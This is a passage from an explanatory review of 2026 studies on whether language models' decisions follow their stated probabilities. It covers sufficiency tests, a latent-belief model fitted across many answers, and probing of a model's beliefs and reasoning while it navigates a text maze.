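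All 16 combinations of model setting and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the model's stated probability, first alone and then together with the model's decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal effort, and 5% for both DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with high effort. The reduction varied widely by task, from 2% for fever to 16% for heart disease.

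The models did better on the second condition. Choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine of the 16 combinations, and the evidence was compatible with this in six more. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated the condition.

A model can fail the sufficiency test even if it acts only on its beliefs. Suppose its belief is 26% for one patient and 34% for another, but it reports both as 30% and diagnoses only the second. The decision then reflects a difference that rounding removed from the report, although the model followed its belief both times. Random variation between the two conversations would have the same effect. The test shows that the stated number is an incomplete summary, but it doesn't identify the cause.

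Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities agree with each other. If a model gives a 50% chance that a patient smokes, and a 40% chance of disease for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, it should give a 25% chance of disease overall. On such checks, the language models were typically much less consistent than a standard statistical predictor, and no model was best throughout. Models that did well at matching decisions to probabilities weren't necessarily better here, since a model's decisions can match its stated probabilities even when those probabilities contradict each other.

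### One belief behind many answers

If a single answer is only a noisy reading of a belief, several answers together should reveal it more clearly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this idea in September. (Wilder was also an author of the February paper.) For each case, they asked a model for 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of them. For each decision, the probability of a "yes" depends on z through

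$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a + b\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where a and b are fitted. The ratio of a to b sets the threshold at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", and b sets how sharply it switches. With b = 1 and a threshold of one third, a model with z = 0.5 would say "yes" 67% of the time. With b = 5 and the same threshold, it would do so 97% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and tested how well it predicted the others. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf from transcripts of a party game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from 2025, to two versions of GPT-5.6 from 2026.

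For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of outputs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

A model with enough freedom can fit almost any behaviour, so accurate predictions on data not used for fitting are stronger evidence. Smolin and Wilder fitted the relationship between belief and decision in two areas and used it to predict decisions in the third. They ran the same test across different wordings of the decision. The predictions remained very accurate for the best language models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions.

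A model can behave predictably and still use the wrong threshold for acting. Twelve of the 13 decisions were each worded in three ways that imply the same threshold for an agent that maximises expected value. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability exceeds one third, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to using the right threshold each time. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described a bet.

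If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a miss, the right threshold for acting is a probability of one third. A model that always acts only at 60% or above would be consistent, but at 50% it would do nothing and lose 1.0 on average, whereas acting would lose 0.5. The hidden belief might also be inaccurate, since the test compares a model's answers only with each other.

Smolin and Wilder's results help explain why all the models in the February study failed the sufficiency test. In another experiment, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about the same case five times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient in two conversations. Yamin and colleagues asked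 for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so some of the mismatch they found may come from these differing beliefs.

The two papers thus conflict less than their titles suggest. The February paper tests whether one stated number contains everything relevant to a decision, and a small error is enough for a model to fail that test. The September paper allows for noise in every answer and tests whether a shared belief predicts most of what a model does. It also covers newer models, and both papers find better agreement in stronger models.

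### From belief to action in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) looked for beliefs inside the network instead of in its answers. It tested only gpt-oss-20b, a model released in 2025. The model moved through a small maze where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole maze as text, reasoned, and chose one of four directions.

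The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity to decode its position, whether it had the key, and whether it had opened the door. They inferred the model's values by finding those that would make its choices most likely. With the decoded belief and these values, they could calculate how much the chosen move lost compared with the best move for someone who knew the true state. They split this loss into two parts. The *belief–action gap* is the loss relative to the best single move under the decoded belief. The rest is the value of knowing the true state before moving.

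Suppose the belief assigns a 60% probability to a position where going up is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and 40% to a position where the values are reversed. Going up has an expected value of 0.6 and going right 0.4, while an agent that knew its position could always get 1. An agent that goes right therefore loses 0.6 on average compared with one that knows its position. Of that loss, 0.2 is the belief–action gap (0.6 − 0.4) and 0.4 is the value of knowing the position (1 − 0.6).

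The table gives the averages over 3,194 decisions. For the "before" figures, the researchers forced the model to choose a direction without reasoning.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning reduced the belief–action gap by over 40%. The reduction was 37% in a smaller set of decisions, made in states that the probes hadn't seen in training. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without making the beliefs more precise. Similarly, in the four-button task, reasoning mainly improved how the model used evidence it already had.

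The measurements behind this conclusion are rough. The model could see the whole maze at every step, so it had no real reason to be unsure of its position, but the probes identified that position exactly only 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. The uncertainty in the "belief" may therefore come mostly from the probes. The inferred values also predicted the model's moves poorly, with 29% accuracy before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. If these values don't describe the model's actual preferences, a move that conflicts with them may still fit those preferences.

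Okcu and colleagues tested more directly when the model decides, by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose a direction. The probability it gave to its eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In the typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When the model also explicitly committed to a move in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens. Some of the reasoning that appeared to support a choice therefore came after the model had made it.

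Further experiments tested what controls the model's choice. When reasoning from one decision was transplanted into another, the model's forced move tended to follow the transplanted text. Editing the internal activity that the probes had decoded had much less effect. Here again, successfully decoding information from a network was weak evidence that the network uses it.

In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway. These are clear cases of a model failing to use information it could state, but three examples don't show how common such failures are. They also come from a much smaller model than GPT-5.6, in a task that takes many steps, whereas Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions and left longer tasks to future work.

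A model whose single decisions agree with its beliefs may still gather evidence poorly. In the four-button task, GPT-5 at high effort lost only 1.9 points in its final answers but 6.4 in its choice of presses. After 15-round games, the button it named had an average posterior probability of 80%, compared with only 61% for the buttons it pressed. The best press and the best answer follow the same rule in that game, so the model had the relevant belief but failed to use it when choosing which button to press.
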